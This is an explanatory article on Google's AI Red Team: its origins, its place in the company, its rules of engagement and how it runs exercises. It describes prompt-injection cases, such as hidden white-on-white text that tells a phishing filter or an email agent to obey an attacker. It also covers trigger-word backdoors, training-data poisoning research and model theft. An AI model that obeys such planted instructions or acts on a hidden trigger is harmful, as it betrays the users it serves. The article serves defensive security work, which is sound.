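# Google's AI Red Team: its origins in Google's security organization, its place in the company and how it works

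## How Google's security red team came to include an AI team

Google's AI Red Team is a group of security engineers and machine-learning specialists who attack Google's AI products as a real adversary would, to find weaknesses before one does. Daniel Fabian, the head of Google's red teams, started it, and Google first described it publicly in July 2023. It is an offshoot of an older red team that has been breaking into Google's systems and tricking its staff since 2010. Nearly everything publicly known about either team comes from Google or from people who have worked there.

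### Red teams, blue teams and the attackers they study

A red team has permission to attack its own organization while playing a chosen adversary. The blue team defends the organization and has to notice and respond to both real and staged attacks. The term "red team" goes back to the early 1960s, when the Pentagon was testing strategic decisions with war games and simulations from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Red stood for the Soviet Union, and in a typical exercise a blue team playing the United States defended against it. *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI Systems* (Fabian and Crisp, 2023), the report that introduced the AI team to the public, takes this history from Micah Zenko's book *Red Team* (2015).

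Security engineers later adopted the idea. An ordinary security test examines a system and lists its flaws, whereas a red team starts with a particular attacker in mind. In *Google expert reveals*, a podcast interview from Swiss Cyber Security Days Talk, Fabian explained that the team first decides who the attacker is, why they are attacking, what they want and what they can do. It then keeps to that profile for the whole exercise.

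To keep the profile realistic, the team relies on threat intelligence, meaning evidence about who real attackers are, what they want and how they work. Security people sort attackers' methods into tactics, techniques and procedures, or TTPs. Sending an employee a deceptive email is one such technique, and moving from that employee's computer to a more valuable one is another. MITRE, an American nonprofit research organization, maintains a widely used catalog of TTPs called ATT&CK and has published a similar set for AI systems. Defenders can go through a list like that and check whether they would notice each TTP.

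Fabian and Crisp also distinguish red teaming from adversarial testing, in which someone tries individual attacks on one component, such as looking for prompts that make a language model produce something it should not. They want the engineers who build a product to do adversarial testing themselves. Brunner, Fabian and colleagues gave an example of each in the slides for *AI red teaming tradecraft*, a 2023 talk at the AI Village of DEF CON, a hacker conference. They classed prompting a model for toxic or biased output as adversarial testing, and their example of red teaming was a crime group that runs coordinated attacks to get past a machine-learning system for detecting abuse. Not everyone in the field makes this distinction, as Fabian and Crisp admit, and much of what other companies call "AI red teaming" would count at Google as adversarial testing.

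### A side project from 2010

The security red team began in 2010 as a "20% project", Google's term for work that employees choose themselves and do outside their main duties. Google says in a profile of the team that managers soon saw its value and that it became a permanent part of the security engineering organization, with several exercises running at once on more than one continent. Its members play national intelligence services, criminals, politically motivated hackers and disgruntled insiders. A main goal of most exercises is to test whether the blue team could have detected the attack sooner or responded faster.

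Also in 2010, Google disclosed Operation Aurora, an intrusion in which a foreign state stole intellectual property from the company and hit at least 20 other firms. Google's *Meet the hackers keeping you safe online*, the announcement of a film series about its security staff, describes a complete overhaul of the company's defenses afterwards, including new specialized teams. Google's profile of the red team attributes its start to employees' own initiative and does not mention Aurora or name a founder.

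### The plasma globes

The exercise that Google most likes to retell took place in 2012. Fabian ran it with Michal Zalewski, a security researcher, who hid small chips in USB-powered plasma globes, glass desk toys with glowing filaments inside. When someone plugged in a globe, the computer recognized it as a keyboard. After a while, the globe sent commands to the computer as though its owner had typed them. The commands downloaded more software, which gave the attackers remote control of the machine.

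Fabian said in the podcast interview that the team searched LinkedIn for employees who had recently passed their fifth anniversary at Google, wrapped the globes as presents and mailed them to headquarters, where Google staff handed them out. Some of the recipients plugged them in. Android Authority's review of the film series, *Here are the craziest stories from the new Hacking Google documentary* (2022), adds that the team was after Google Glass, the company's head-mounted display, and reached it through a series of compromised machines.

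Zalewski published his own version, *The Google plasma globe affair of 2012*, after the film came out. The two men agree on the essentials, including that the typing took about a tenth of a second. Fabian mentions "a bunch" of globes, and Zalewski says there were five, bought on eBay. Fabian presents the exercise as the red team's work, but Zalewski calls it a side project of the two of them, which suggests that some of the team's work was still done on the side two years after its founding. Zalewski also writes that Google's video "gets some small details wrong", but does not say which. He says only that the recipients got the globes under a flimsy pretense, so the story of the anniversary presents depends on Fabian's account. Neither man says how many people plugged one in.

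Five globes were too few to measure how gullible Google's employees were, but the exercise proved that this kind of attack could work. Zalewski recalls that in 2012 security staff worried about malicious files on memory sticks and about chargers that copied data from phones, while companies' security tools did little to check keyboards. The attack relied on people trusting presents and on computers accepting keyboard input, not on a flaw in any Google product. The exercise also shows the discipline that separates red teaming from a prank. Zalewski and Fabian could have found out which operating system each target used and prepared for that one alone, but they considered this cheating because an outsider would not have known. Instead, they went to considerable trouble to make the globes work on all three systems that Google supported.

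### Fabian's case for a second team

Fabian came to this work from penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with its owner's consent in order to report its weaknesses. According to The Org's *Daniel Fabian*, a career profile on a third-party website, he led such tests at the consultancy SEC Consult and taught a course on the subject at the University of Applied Sciences in Hagenberg, Austria, before holding a series of security jobs at Google. The profile is weak evidence for the details, but the DEF CON slides support the general account. They describe Fabian as a former "red teamer & pentester" who was by then leading Google's "Security, Privacy, and ML Red Teams". "ML Red Team" (ML stands for machine learning) is another name for the AI Red Team.

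Fabian was Head of Google Red Teams in July 2023 and Director, Red Teaming, in March 2026, when Fabian and Rosenblatt (2026), in *How Google Does It*, described the AI team's methods. By August 2026 he was again signing as Head of Google Red Teams, in *The Evolving Role of the Red Team in the Era of Agentic Security* (2026). The security red team may have its own leader under him. According to an undated conference biography in *Hacking Google*, Stefan Friedli joined the company in 2019 and is "leading the red team today". Fabian has said that he started the AI team. The record shows that he ran an exercise for the security red team in 2012 and later led that team, but it doesn't show that he founded it.

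Fabian's main argument for a separate team was that attacking AI systems properly takes a background in machine learning, which the security red team did not have. "Personally, I'm not an AI expert," he said in the podcast interview. Ordinary security engineers find these systems daunting because they are complex and hard to understand. He also expected AI to turn up in more and more real products, and every model brings training data and infrastructure that an attacker might get at.

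In *Google's AI Red Team*, a Help Net Security interview from soon after the public announcement, Fabian said it would be hard to find anyone who can both hack into systems and poison models, that is, corrupt what a model learns by tampering with its training data. Pairing a hacker with a machine-learning specialist provides both skills. In his hypothetical example, the security red team compromises an employee with something like the plasma globe from 2012 and gains access to internal systems. The AI Red Team then uses that access to put a backdoor into a model, meaning a hidden behavior that only a particular input triggers.

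The pace of the work differs too. The security red team can usually start trying to exploit a likely weakness as soon as it finds one. On the AI side, Fabian told Help Net Security, someone often has to first work out how an attack from a research paper could succeed against a real product.

All this is a good argument for hiring specialists, but less clearly one for giving them their own team, since Google could have added them to its existing red team. The separation is mild in practice because Fabian leads both teams and they often run exercises together. Brunner and colleagues suggest that a conventional red team may be enough for a company that only calls someone else's model over the internet. They suggest machine-learning specialists are needed when a company develops models or builds them into its products, and Google does both.

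Fabian has since softened the point about expertise. Fabian and Rosenblatt wrote in 2026 that many attacks on AI "don't require a PhD in CS and Math" and that the most important asset is the ability to think like an attacker, which most red teams already have. Their example was prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in text that a model will read, such as an email, and the model obeys them. They still held that the AI Red Team needs specialists for complex technical attacks. These positions are consistent if the need for specialists depends on the attack. Writing a deceptive email takes cunning more than mathematics, but Fabian said in 2023 that planting a backdoor by altering a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, takes a great deal of machine-learning expertise.

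### When the AI team began

Google has not published a founding date, and the sources that suggest one disagree. ZDNET's *Hacking AI*, published soon after the July 2023 announcement, says Google created the team "about a year and a half ago", which points to early 2022. ZDNET drew on an interview Fabian gave to The Register, a technology news site, but does not attribute the figure to him. Cloud Security Podcast by Google (2025) introduced a talk at RSA, a large security conference, as the lessons of "two years of AI red teaming at Google". Counting back from the first half of 2025 gives the first half of 2023, more than a year after ZDNET's date. Google has not explained the difference, but the speakers may have counted from about the time the team became public, or drawn only on their more recent exercises.

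A caption in the report by Fabian and Crisp is inconclusive evidence that the AI team existed by October 2022, when the film series *Hacking Google* came out. The caption includes the words "Meet Google's dedicated AI Red Team in Episode 003", but the written accounts of that episode describe only the security red team and don't mention AI. In its announcement of the series, Google gave the episode one line, about a team whose job is to "hack Google from the inside". Android Authority reported on the plasma globes, Google Glass and the rules that the team must follow. Hackaday's *Hacking Google with Plasma* (2022) also covered the globe, along with a story about the first crash test dummy. Fabian himself, speaking on the Swiss podcast, called the episode simply "the red team".

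So the caption is probably loosely worded, and it cannot be used to date the team's start. The team was certainly at work before July 2023, because Fabian and Crisp drew their lessons from exercises it had already run. Some press coverage obscured this, such as a Help Net Security article that described an announcement about the team's "formation", as if the team were new. The best estimate available is early 2022, but its only source is one unattributed sentence.

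### SAIF and the announcement of July 2023

In June 2023 Google published the Secure AI Framework, or SAIF, its guidance for organizations that build or use AI. Fabian and Crisp list six elements:

- extend the security foundations that an organization already has to its AI systems
- bring AI within the scope of detection and response
- automate defenses, to keep up with existing and new threats
- keep controls consistent across platforms
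- adjust those controls quickly as feedback comes in
- judge the risks of an AI system in the setting of the business process around it

SAIF is meant to address model theft, training data poisoning, prompt injection and the extraction of confidential information from what a model has learned. It is based on the view that ordinary software security practices apply just as much to AI. Fabian and Crisp expected most attacks on real AI systems to be "run-of-the-mill", with some new kinds as well. Given that view, it made sense to grow an AI red team out of a security red team and to keep the two close.

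Google announced the team publicly a month later. SiliconANGLE's *How Google's AI Red Team is shaping the future of cybersecurity* (2023) covered the announcement on July 19. Eponymous Pickle's *Google's AI Red Team* (2023), a blog post that reproduces the text, includes Fabian's opening statement that Google was publishing information about the team "for the first time". Fabian and Jacob Crisp, Google's global head of strategic response, released their report on July 19 at the Aspen Security Forum, a gathering of officials and executives in Colorado. In it they presented red teaming as one of the capabilities that support SAIF, to use alongside penetration testing, security audits and similar methods, and described six types of attack that the team simulates.

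Google's executives promoted the report in much the same words. In *The Prompt*, Venables (2023) asked Royal Hansen, the vice president of privacy, safety and security engineering, why AI needs a red team. Hansen replied that red teaming would "play a decisive role in preparing every organization for attacks on AI systems", a phrase that also appears in the report and in Fabian's announcement. Google closed that announcement by recommending that every organization run regular red-team exercises to protect the critical AI in its large public systems.

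## Where the AI Red Team sits and which teams it works with

Google has not stated in its publications whether the AI Red Team is formally part of the security engineering organization. The security red team is, and Fabian, who leads both teams, told Help Net Security in 2023 that they were "organizationally closely aligned". Heather Adkins is a vice president of security engineering. Royal Hansen still headed privacy, safety and security engineering in February 2026, when he wrote an edition of *Cloud CISO Perspectives* (2026), a Google Cloud newsletter. Fabian may report to Hansen through Adkins, but Google's publications don't include his reporting line.

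In the 2023 announcement, Fabian said the AI Red Team draws on threat intelligence from Mandiant and the Threat Analysis Group, Trust and Safety's testing of content abuse, and Google DeepMind's research on new attacks. DeepMind is the company's main AI laboratory. Fabian and Rosenblatt gave nearly the same list in March 2026, with Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) in place of the Threat Analysis Group. The AI Red Team gives its results to the detection and response staff, the teams that own the systems it attacked, and Google's leadership. Fabian told Help Net Security that when a weakness has no simple fix, the team works with Google's researchers to look for one.

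### Evidence about attackers

The Threat Analysis Group was Google's in-house unit for tracking hackers who target the company and its users, especially those working for governments. In 2022 Google bought Mandiant, an American company that investigated break-ins for hacked organizations. Google later combined the Threat Analysis Group with Mandiant's intelligence analysts to form GTIG, which was publishing under that name by early 2025. GTIG's chief analyst, John Hultquist, came to Google with Mandiant, according to his biography in SC Media's *Outpacing the Adversary with AI Threat Defense* (2026).

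Fabian's 2026 list still names Mandiant alongside Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), probably because Mandiant's investigators continue to respond to break-ins while GTIG's analysts study the investigators' findings. The May 2026 edition of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* drew on Mandiant's investigations, Gemini (Google's family of AI models) and GTIG's own research.

Threat intelligence about attacks on AI has long been limited. Fabian told Help Net Security in 2023 that it was "still a bit scarce", so the team added its own ideas about what attackers might target in future. In the summer of 2023, Brunner and colleagues described a growing number of real attacks on AI systems, but the number was evidently still small. In March 2026 Fabian and Rosenblatt still wrote of the "fortunate rarity (so far)" of such attacks, in contrast to the many past breaches that ordinary defenses build on. They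 treat the shortage as a reason to have an AI red team, since staged attacks let a company learn without waiting for real ones. That is fair, but the shortage also makes it hard to check whether the staged attacks resemble future real ones.

Sandra Joyce, the vice president in charge of Google Threat Intelligence, wrote in *Recent advances in how threat actors use AI tools* that attackers were no longer using AI only to save time and had begun to experiment with AI-enabled malware in live operations. Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) later reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI. (A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.) The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google says that GTIG's discovery may have prevented this.

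The group published more findings in the September 2026 edition of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes one of its cases, which Mandiant investigated. An attacker, probably motivated by money, broke into an organization's cloud infrastructure and used a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions to build a group of AI agents there. The agents followed ready-made playbooks to scan for targets and harvest credentials. They solved technical problems and changed network addresses without a human operator, and the campaign compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* takes its title from Hultquist's comment on the findings.

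Most of these findings, however, concern attackers who use AI as a tool, while the AI Red Team imitates people who attack AI systems. In the September case, for example, AI agents stole credentials. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, reports that attackers are also targeting companies' proprietary AI assets and stealing access to paid AI services. Those are attacks on AI in a sense, but someone with a stolen password can get into an AI account in the same way as any other account. They fit Fabian and Crisp's expectation that most attacks on AI systems would be ordinary ones, and they provide little evidence of how often anyone poisons training data or plants a backdoor in a model.

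GTIG's findings are more useful to the red teams as a guide to method. Fabian and Rosenblatt write that Google is putting a lot of effort into using AI for red teaming, partly because real attackers use it. They worry that an attacker could move fast enough to take sensitive data before the first alert reaches a blue team analyst. The red teams can try to match the pace of a real theft that took less than six hours. In August 2026 Fabian wrote that the red team's mission had not changed but the way it works was going through "a profound transformation".

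Google has not disclosed how quickly intelligence from GTIG reaches its own red teams. SecurityBrief UK quoted Joyce promising customers of Wiz, a cloud-security company whose services Google is combining with its own, red-team exercises that copy what a real attacker did that week or the week before. The article describes this as work in progress that still needs engineering. Because this is a product for customers, it is at most a sign of what Google thinks good intelligence can do for a red team.

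### Trust and Safety

Trust and Safety is the part of Google that deals with people who misuse its products, for instance to spread abusive content. Its testers try to get AI systems to produce or let through material that Google's rules forbid. Fabian and Rosenblatt call this "content abuse red teaming", although much of it would be adversarial testing by the definition Fabian used in 2023. Google's staff don't strictly distinguish between red teaming and adversarial testing.

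The two groups have worked together since at least July 2023, when Hansen told Venables in an interview that the AI Red Team had worked with Trust and Safety to help prevent content abuse. He gave this as an example of why attacks on AI should be combined with older kinds of red teaming, but did not name a product or describe a result. He also said that the lines between safety and security were blurring. A trick that gets a chatbot to write something hateful may also get it to reveal something private, and both pranksters and criminals may try it. Brunner and colleagues accordingly counted three kinds of damage from attacks on AI: security breaches, privacy breaches and misuse of a product's features.

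Trust and Safety has since taken on a larger role in testing AI. According to Google's *Building for our AI future*, the company reorganized its responsible AI teams in April 2024 and moved several into Trust and Safety, where it was investing more in AI testing.

### DeepMind's own red team

DeepMind's contribution is harder to determine because DeepMind has had its own red team. In 2023 Mikel Rodriguez led what he called the "ReBl" team, which combined red and blue teams. An Indiana University article about a talk he gave there that fall called him the leader of "the AI Red Team at Google DeepMind". His team was separate from Fabian's, though the two are easy to confuse.

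Rodriguez had earlier helped lead AI red teams for the US Department of Defense. In the Indiana talk he described an early case in which a government body wanted to know why a voice-identification system had let through a series of suspicious logins. The investigators found that the attack used a buffer overflow, an old and common memory bug, and OpenCV, a free software library. The case led Rodriguez to ask how to red-team whole AI systems and "not just algorithms".

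The two teams presented *AI red teaming tradecraft* together at DEF CON in August 2023, with the subtitle "A team of teams approach". Rodriguez and Fabian spoke alongside Thomas Brunner, a member of Google's AI Red Team who had done research on attacking models without access to their inner workings, and Sarah Hodkinson, a program manager who led red teams for multimodal research, meaning work on models that handle images or sound as well as text. Their slides match kinds of testing to the places where an organization might use AI:

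| Where the AI is | Security red team | AI Red Team | Adversarial testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model reached through an interface (API) | May be enough by itself | Not listed | Not listed |
| A model under development | Attacks the infrastructure and supply chain | Joins research to anticipate threats | Tests the model |
| A product with a model built in | Takes part | Takes part | Takes part |

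The middle row covers most of the work at a laboratory like DeepMind. Brunner and colleagues advised red teamers to join research projects early, agree on how to measure results and get to know the people who will build the defenses. For products, they recommended exercises closer to Fabian's usual ones, followed by clear bug reports.

The slides don't assign each cell of this scheme to a named team at Google. Rodriguez was more specific at Indiana University, where he said his team concentrated on models and worked with another group that red-teamed systems. The article doesn't name that group, but it is most likely Fabian's. One of Rodriguez's examples shows why neither team could work alone. A user might upload an image that causes the model to open a calendar and reveal when the calendar's owner is free. The image fools the model, but the harm is possible only because the product connects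 the model to a calendar.

The current status of DeepMind's team is unclear. On an undated personal website, Rodriguez now describes leading research in DeepMind's "Frontier & AGI Security Group" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) and does not mention the red and blue team. Google may have renamed the team, merged it into the new group or put someone else in charge.

The research Rodriguez lists there gives some idea of what DeepMind can offer. For one study, Rodriguez and colleagues analyzed more than 12,000 real instances of AI use in cyberattacks that GTIG had cataloged. They derived seven typical attack sequences and looked for the steps at which AI could make an attack much cheaper. They also built 50 new challenges to test models' hacking abilities. The study was meant partly to help defenders imitate attackers who use AI, so threat intelligence can reach a red team through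 DeepMind as well as directly. Another project, STAR, was about social harms. It systematically varied the instructions given to human testers so that they covered more ground. It also considered testers' backgrounds when judging harm to particular groups, which a security red team would be unlikely to think of doing.

### The changes of August 2026

*The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) announced changes to DeepMind's leadership on August 5, 2026. Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chairman (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the chief technology officer, now runs the unit and reports to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Jeff Dean, DeepMind's chief scientist, left with several colleagues to start a company. Google said that Dean's departure was unconnected to Hassabis's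 change of role (Axios, *Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026). At the time, Google's next large model was months behind schedule and rivals were pulling ahead.

Later that month, news came that Google was moving a responsibility team of roughly 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs, the organization that handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported concern inside the company that the team would lose some of its independence and become less able to spot risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also raised a concern about access.

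Google had argued for the opposite arrangement in 2024, when it moved Responsible AI teams from its research division into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". The 90 people who moved in 2026 may or may not include members of those teams, but the same argument seems to apply to them.

No available source links the move to the AI Red Team. Fabian was still signing as Head of Google Red Teams on August 13, after the change at the top of DeepMind but before the responsibility team was due to move. The move could affect the AI Red Team indirectly if the people who share research on attacks with it were among the 90. Rodriguez's group is less likely to have been included, because it has a different name and a security remit, but the reports don't list who moved.

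### What security offers and what it can miss

The strongest reason to keep the AI Red Team close to security is that it can easily work with the security red and blue teams. Some attacks on a model start from inside the company's network, and the security red team knows how to get there. The blue team can practice against attacks on AI before it faces real ones. Brunner and colleagues also wanted an AI red team to collect data across exercises on how well defenses work, which is easier for a permanent team that keeps facing the same defenders. Because security staff don't build the models, they have less reason than the developers to hope that an attack fails.

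The weakness comes from the method, which begins with choosing an attacker. In the same slides, Brunner and colleagues assume that attackers "act rationally and economically", and they sort threats to AI into three levels. At the first level, the model itself gives biased answers, invents facts or threatens the user. At the second, the user attacks the model, and at the third, an outsider takes control of it and uses it against the user. Fabian's method suits the second and third levels well, but most problems at the first level involve no attacker to imitate. Fabian and Rosenblatt think a model by itself is rarely an attractive target, except to someone who wants to steal it. That view makes sense for security, but it is little help in finding out whether a model will give misleading answers to honest questions.

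Other people at Google do that work, chiefly in Trust and Safety and at DeepMind, and the AI Red Team's narrow focus is reasonable only as long as they do it well. If the responsibility team does find it harder to examine new models from within global affairs, the AI Red Team is poorly placed to make up for it.

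## How the team plans and runs an attack exercise

The AI Red Team's mission, in the words of Fabian and Crisp, is to "simulate threat actors targeting AI deployments". They gave it four goals in 2023:

- assess how simulated attacks would affect users and products, and find ways to make them more resilient
- test new AI features for detecting and preventing attacks, and work out how an attacker might get past them
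- help the blue team notice attacks early and practice its response
- make developers aware of the risks of using AI, and argue for security spending where the risks justify it

These goals explain why Google separates red teaming from adversarial testing. Finding a prompt that makes a model misbehave reveals something about the model, but not whether the blue team would notice an attack or what a criminal could gain from it. Fabian and Crisp note that an attack can be fairly harmless against a model in isolation but catastrophic when the model is part of a product with access to sensitive data. Conversely, some attacks that succeed in a laboratory don't work on real products.

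When the team stages a whole attack, it follows one attacker along a few routes, so it will miss many weaknesses that automated tests could find by trying thousands of prompts. Fabian and Crisp therefore treat automated adversarial testing as the foundation and red teaming as a supplement.

### Choosing an attacker and a method

An exercise starts with the choice of an attacker and a goal. The Google Red Team's *so you want a red team exercise* (2020), a guide for Google staff who request an exercise, defines one as a "goal-oriented simulation of an attacker targeting a part of our company". Brunner and colleagues add that, before attacking, a team should assess the threats, agree on the rules, involve the organization's leaders and establish who will fix whatever it finds.

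The team then thinks of ways this attacker might reach the goal. Fabian said on Swiss Cyber Security Days Talk that even government hackers have bosses, performance reviews and something like a nine-to-five job, so they look for the easiest way in. By 2023 researchers had published hundreds of papers on attacking AI, many based on laboratory work. The AI Red Team reads new research, checks where Google is adding AI to its products, and sets aside attacks that are still too theoretical. One of its main jobs is adapting the rest to work against a real product.

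Fabian and Crisp listed six types of attack that they considered realistic, and Fabian and Rosenblatt gave the same six in March 2026:

- Prompt attacks work through the text that a model reads, as in prompt injection.
- In training data extraction, the attacker gets a model to reproduce parts of its training data word for word. Researchers have recovered people's names, addresses and phone numbers this way, even when the details appeared only once in the data.
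- A backdoor makes a model respond to a trigger, such as a certain word. An attacker can also hide code in a model's file that runs when someone loads it.
- An adversarial example is an input that looks or sounds normal to a person but makes a model go badly wrong. A photo that plainly shows a dog, for instance, may come out as a cat.
- Data poisoning, or tampering with training data, can have much the same result as a backdoor.
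- Exfiltration means stealing the model. A thief can copy the file, or send the model a great many queries and train an imitation on the answers.

Backdoors and data poisoning are easy to confuse. Fabian and Crisp illustrate both with a student who wants top marks from a model that grades essays. In the backdoor attack, the developers have protected the model against prompt attacks but forgotten to restrict access to the model itself, so the student gets hold of it and trains it a little further to give the best grade to any essay containing the word "Serendipity". In the data poisoning attack, the student gets into the training data and adds the word to all the best essays.

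### The phishing filter

Fabian and Crisp's first example is a prompt attack on an email service that uses a general-purpose language model to classify each incoming email as phishing or legitimate. A criminal who suspects that the service uses a model, but knows no details, adds a paragraph to a phishing email in white text on a white background, telling the model to classify the message as legitimate. The recipient can't see this paragraph, but the model reads it. Because the service's instructions and the email reach the model as one piece of text, the model may follow the criminal's instruction.

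If the trick works, the phishing email gets through. Fabian and Crisp say the criminal loses nothing if it fails, because the filter might have caught the email anyway and the victim never sees the extra text. The paragraph takes almost no effort to write, and the criminal can put it in every email. The attack is therefore worth trying even if it rarely works, so it is a realistic choice for a red team imitating someone who watches costs. This argument assumes that the filter doesn't treat white-on-white text as a sign of phishing. If it did, the criminal would have something to lose.

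### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

In 2023, Fabian and Crisp wrote that, according to recent research, an attacker needs to control only 0.01% of a dataset to poison a model, a figure that is now out of date. They imagined someone buying expired web domains that used to carry material about a politician and filling them with praise, so that a model trained on the web would always mention that politician favorably. The paper they linked to, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), took the 0.01% figure from earlier work and quoted it while discussing image datasets. The paper itself found that in each of ten large datasets, more than 0.01% of the data was on expired domains that anyone could buy.

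For language models, the number of poisoned documents now looks like a better measure than their percentage of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They added 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text, about a sixtieth of the older figure. If the number needed stays roughly constant, poisoning becomes easier as datasets grow, because the same few poisoned documents can go unnoticed among more clean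 ones.

Gibberish is easy to teach, however. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a harder backdoor, one that makes an AI agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. They poisoned 0.1% of the data in the first stage of training and kept the later stages clean. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, their largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on about 93% of test prompts. The attack still worked occasionally when they cut the poison to 0.0005%. The amount of poisoned data an attacker needs therefore depends heavily on what the attacker wants the model to do and how reliably, so a red team can't use a single threshold for every attack.

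### Combining a break-in with an attack on the model

Some of the six attacks require only the access that any customer has, but others start from inside the company. Fabian gave Help Net Security a fictional example of the second kind, in which the security red team compromises an employee and the AI Red Team then backdoors a model. Suppose that the model detects abuse, as in one of Fabian and Crisp's examples, and the backdoor makes it answer "SAFE" whenever the input contains a particular trigger. The security red team would use the employee's computer to reach the system that holds the model. The AI Red Team would then alter the model so that it still behaved normally on inputs without the trigger.

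The blue team might stop this by spotting the malicious software on the employee's computer, the unusual access to the model, or the change to the model's file. Noticing any of these takes little knowledge of machine learning, which fits Fabian and Crisp's observation that defenders can detect many attacks on AI in the same way as any others. If the AI team already had the model when the exercise began, the exercise would test only whether the blue team detected the change to the file. But if the blue team caught the intruder on the employee's computer, nobody would find out whether the backdoor worked.

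Fabian estimated in the podcast interview that "probably only between 5 to maximum 10%" of a hacker's attacks succeed. He gave no data and was speaking about hacking in general, before the conversation turned to AI, so the estimate is not a success rate for the AI Red Team or a measure of Google's defenses. At that rate, a hacker would make 10 to 20 attempts for every success, and a realistic goal often takes several successes in a row. Fabian said that the team learns something about the system from each failed attempt. Even in a promising attack, the team may wait a long time for someone to click a link, then discover a bug in its own code.

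### Rules of engagement

Brunner and colleagues wrote in their slides that "everything is in scope" in a red-team exercise. Google's rules are stricter than that suggests. Fabian and Rosenblatt say that the team has few limits on what it can target but strict ones on what it can do. Their article and Fabian's podcast interview give six main rules, each of which makes an exercise less like a real attack:

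| Rule | Cost in realism |
|---|---|
| Attack only systems, services and devices that Alphabet, Google's parent company, fully owns and manages | The team can't break in through a supplier or an employee's own phone |
| Never touch real customer data | The team can't take what many real thieves want most |
| Never threaten, bribe or coerce anyone | The team can't blackmail an employee or pay one for access |
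| Make no physical attacks | The team can't test what a burglar could do |
| Check that an attack won't crash a system or do other harm | The team works more slowly than a careless attacker and can't carry out real sabotage |
| Record every action | The team leaves a full account that a real intruder would avoid leaving |

The team can partly make up for the ban on customer data. For example, it creates a test account when an exercise involves attacking a Gmail user. If the scenario involves a victim in a particular country, the team asks someone to open the account there, using local internet addresses, because the blue team checks such details when deciding whether an attack is real.

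The rule that the team may attack only Alphabet's own systems is harder to get around. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes an attacker who poisoned a software package, which a developer's AI coding assistant recommended installing. The attacker then stole source code from the developer's employer, a software company. Google's team could stage what happens after such a package arrives, but it couldn't attack an outside supplier to deliver it.

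The activity log also has a drawback, because the blue team can use it to find out that an attack is only an exercise. Google's older profile of the security red team says that defenders can look up the team's actions at any time during exercises that test detection. This saves them from spending hours on a staged attack while a real one is under way, but these exercises then don't show how the blue team would cope with an intruder it couldn't identify. Google runs other exercises to test the whole response, up to isolating and removing the attackers. Senior engineers oversee all of them, and Google accepts that safety and documentation sometimes come before realism.

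### Comparing notes and telling the story

After an exercise, the red team goes through its log with the blue team to see which actions the defenders detected and which they missed. The log also protects the red teamers, since they can use it to prove what they did and didn't do.

The team then writes what Google calls an attack narrative for the people who need to act on the results. Brunner and colleagues describe red teamers as "storytellers" who connect a security risk to its effect on the business. An executive may find it easier to act on the story of how one deceptive email led to a corrupted model than on a list of flaws. A good story can also make an unlikely attack seem likely, especially when the team has had to guess what future attackers will do. The narrative is most useful if it distinguishes the steps real attackers have already taken from those the team imagined.

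Fabian told Help Net Security that Google applies the lessons to every product that could benefit, not only the one the team attacked. Fabian and Crisp also recommend trying new techniques on old targets, which might reveal weaknesses earlier exercises missed.

### Persuasion and agents

By March 2026 Fabian and Rosenblatt were comparing attacks on AI to social engineering, which means manipulating people. Conventional exploits are generally repeatable, but a model's responses vary, so an attacker can keep rewording a request until one version works. A failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that a product is safe. Hu and colleagues allowed for this by giving their agent 32 tries at each prompt, reasoning that a real attacker gets many chances and needs only one success. Google has not said how many attempts its own team makes before concluding that a defense holds.

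Fabian and Rosenblatt also write that the "vast majority" of security problems with AI appear only once a model is part of a product and able to act. The worst the phishing filter could do was mislabel an email. In the podcast interview, Fabian described the same white-on-white trick aimed at an agent that manages someone's email. The hidden text instructs the agent to forward all future messages to the attacker. Other agents can order food or unlock a front door. The attack method has hardly changed since 2023, but it can do more damage because models are now allowed to do more.

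Agents can also carry out attacks. In August, Fabian (2026) argued in *The Evolving Role of the Red Team* that defending against attackers who use agents had become the biggest blind spot for blue teams, which may be unable to tell a malicious agent from the ones employees use for work. Fabian advised red teams to build their own attacking agent. A team might start by automating one part of its usual exercises, such as gathering information about the target, getting in, or moving from one computer to another. It would then automate another part with each exercise and eventually connect them through a coordinating program that could run a whole attack.

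Such an agent would suit some scenarios better than others. Fabian expects ransomware gangs to adopt agents readily because they care most about speed and volume and can tolerate mistakes. Attackers with one carefully chosen target are more reluctant, because a mistake by the agent could lose them access they worked hard to gain. Fabian also wrote that there was little evidence yet of what attackers were building. Mandiant provided more within weeks, reporting in September that attackers had moved from asking chatbots for help to having agents run parts of their operations.

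Fabian's post is advice to other organizations. He doesn't say there, or in his March article with Rosenblatt, whether Google's red teams have built such an agent. Google has been more specific about tools that other groups use. Betz and Shah (2026), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, described Mantis, a set of agents that search Google Cloud's source code for flaws. One agent plans the search, others examine the code, and others weed out false alarms. The system then tests AI-written exploits in an isolated environment before it alerts developers. Mandiant has a similar system for reviewing source code, which its staff have used in red-team operations and other work, as Tarre (2026) reports in *Google Cloud unveils AI harness that finds flaws fast*. Both systems look for flaws in code, while the agent that Fabian recommends would also have to get through a live network as the blue team tried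 to catch it.

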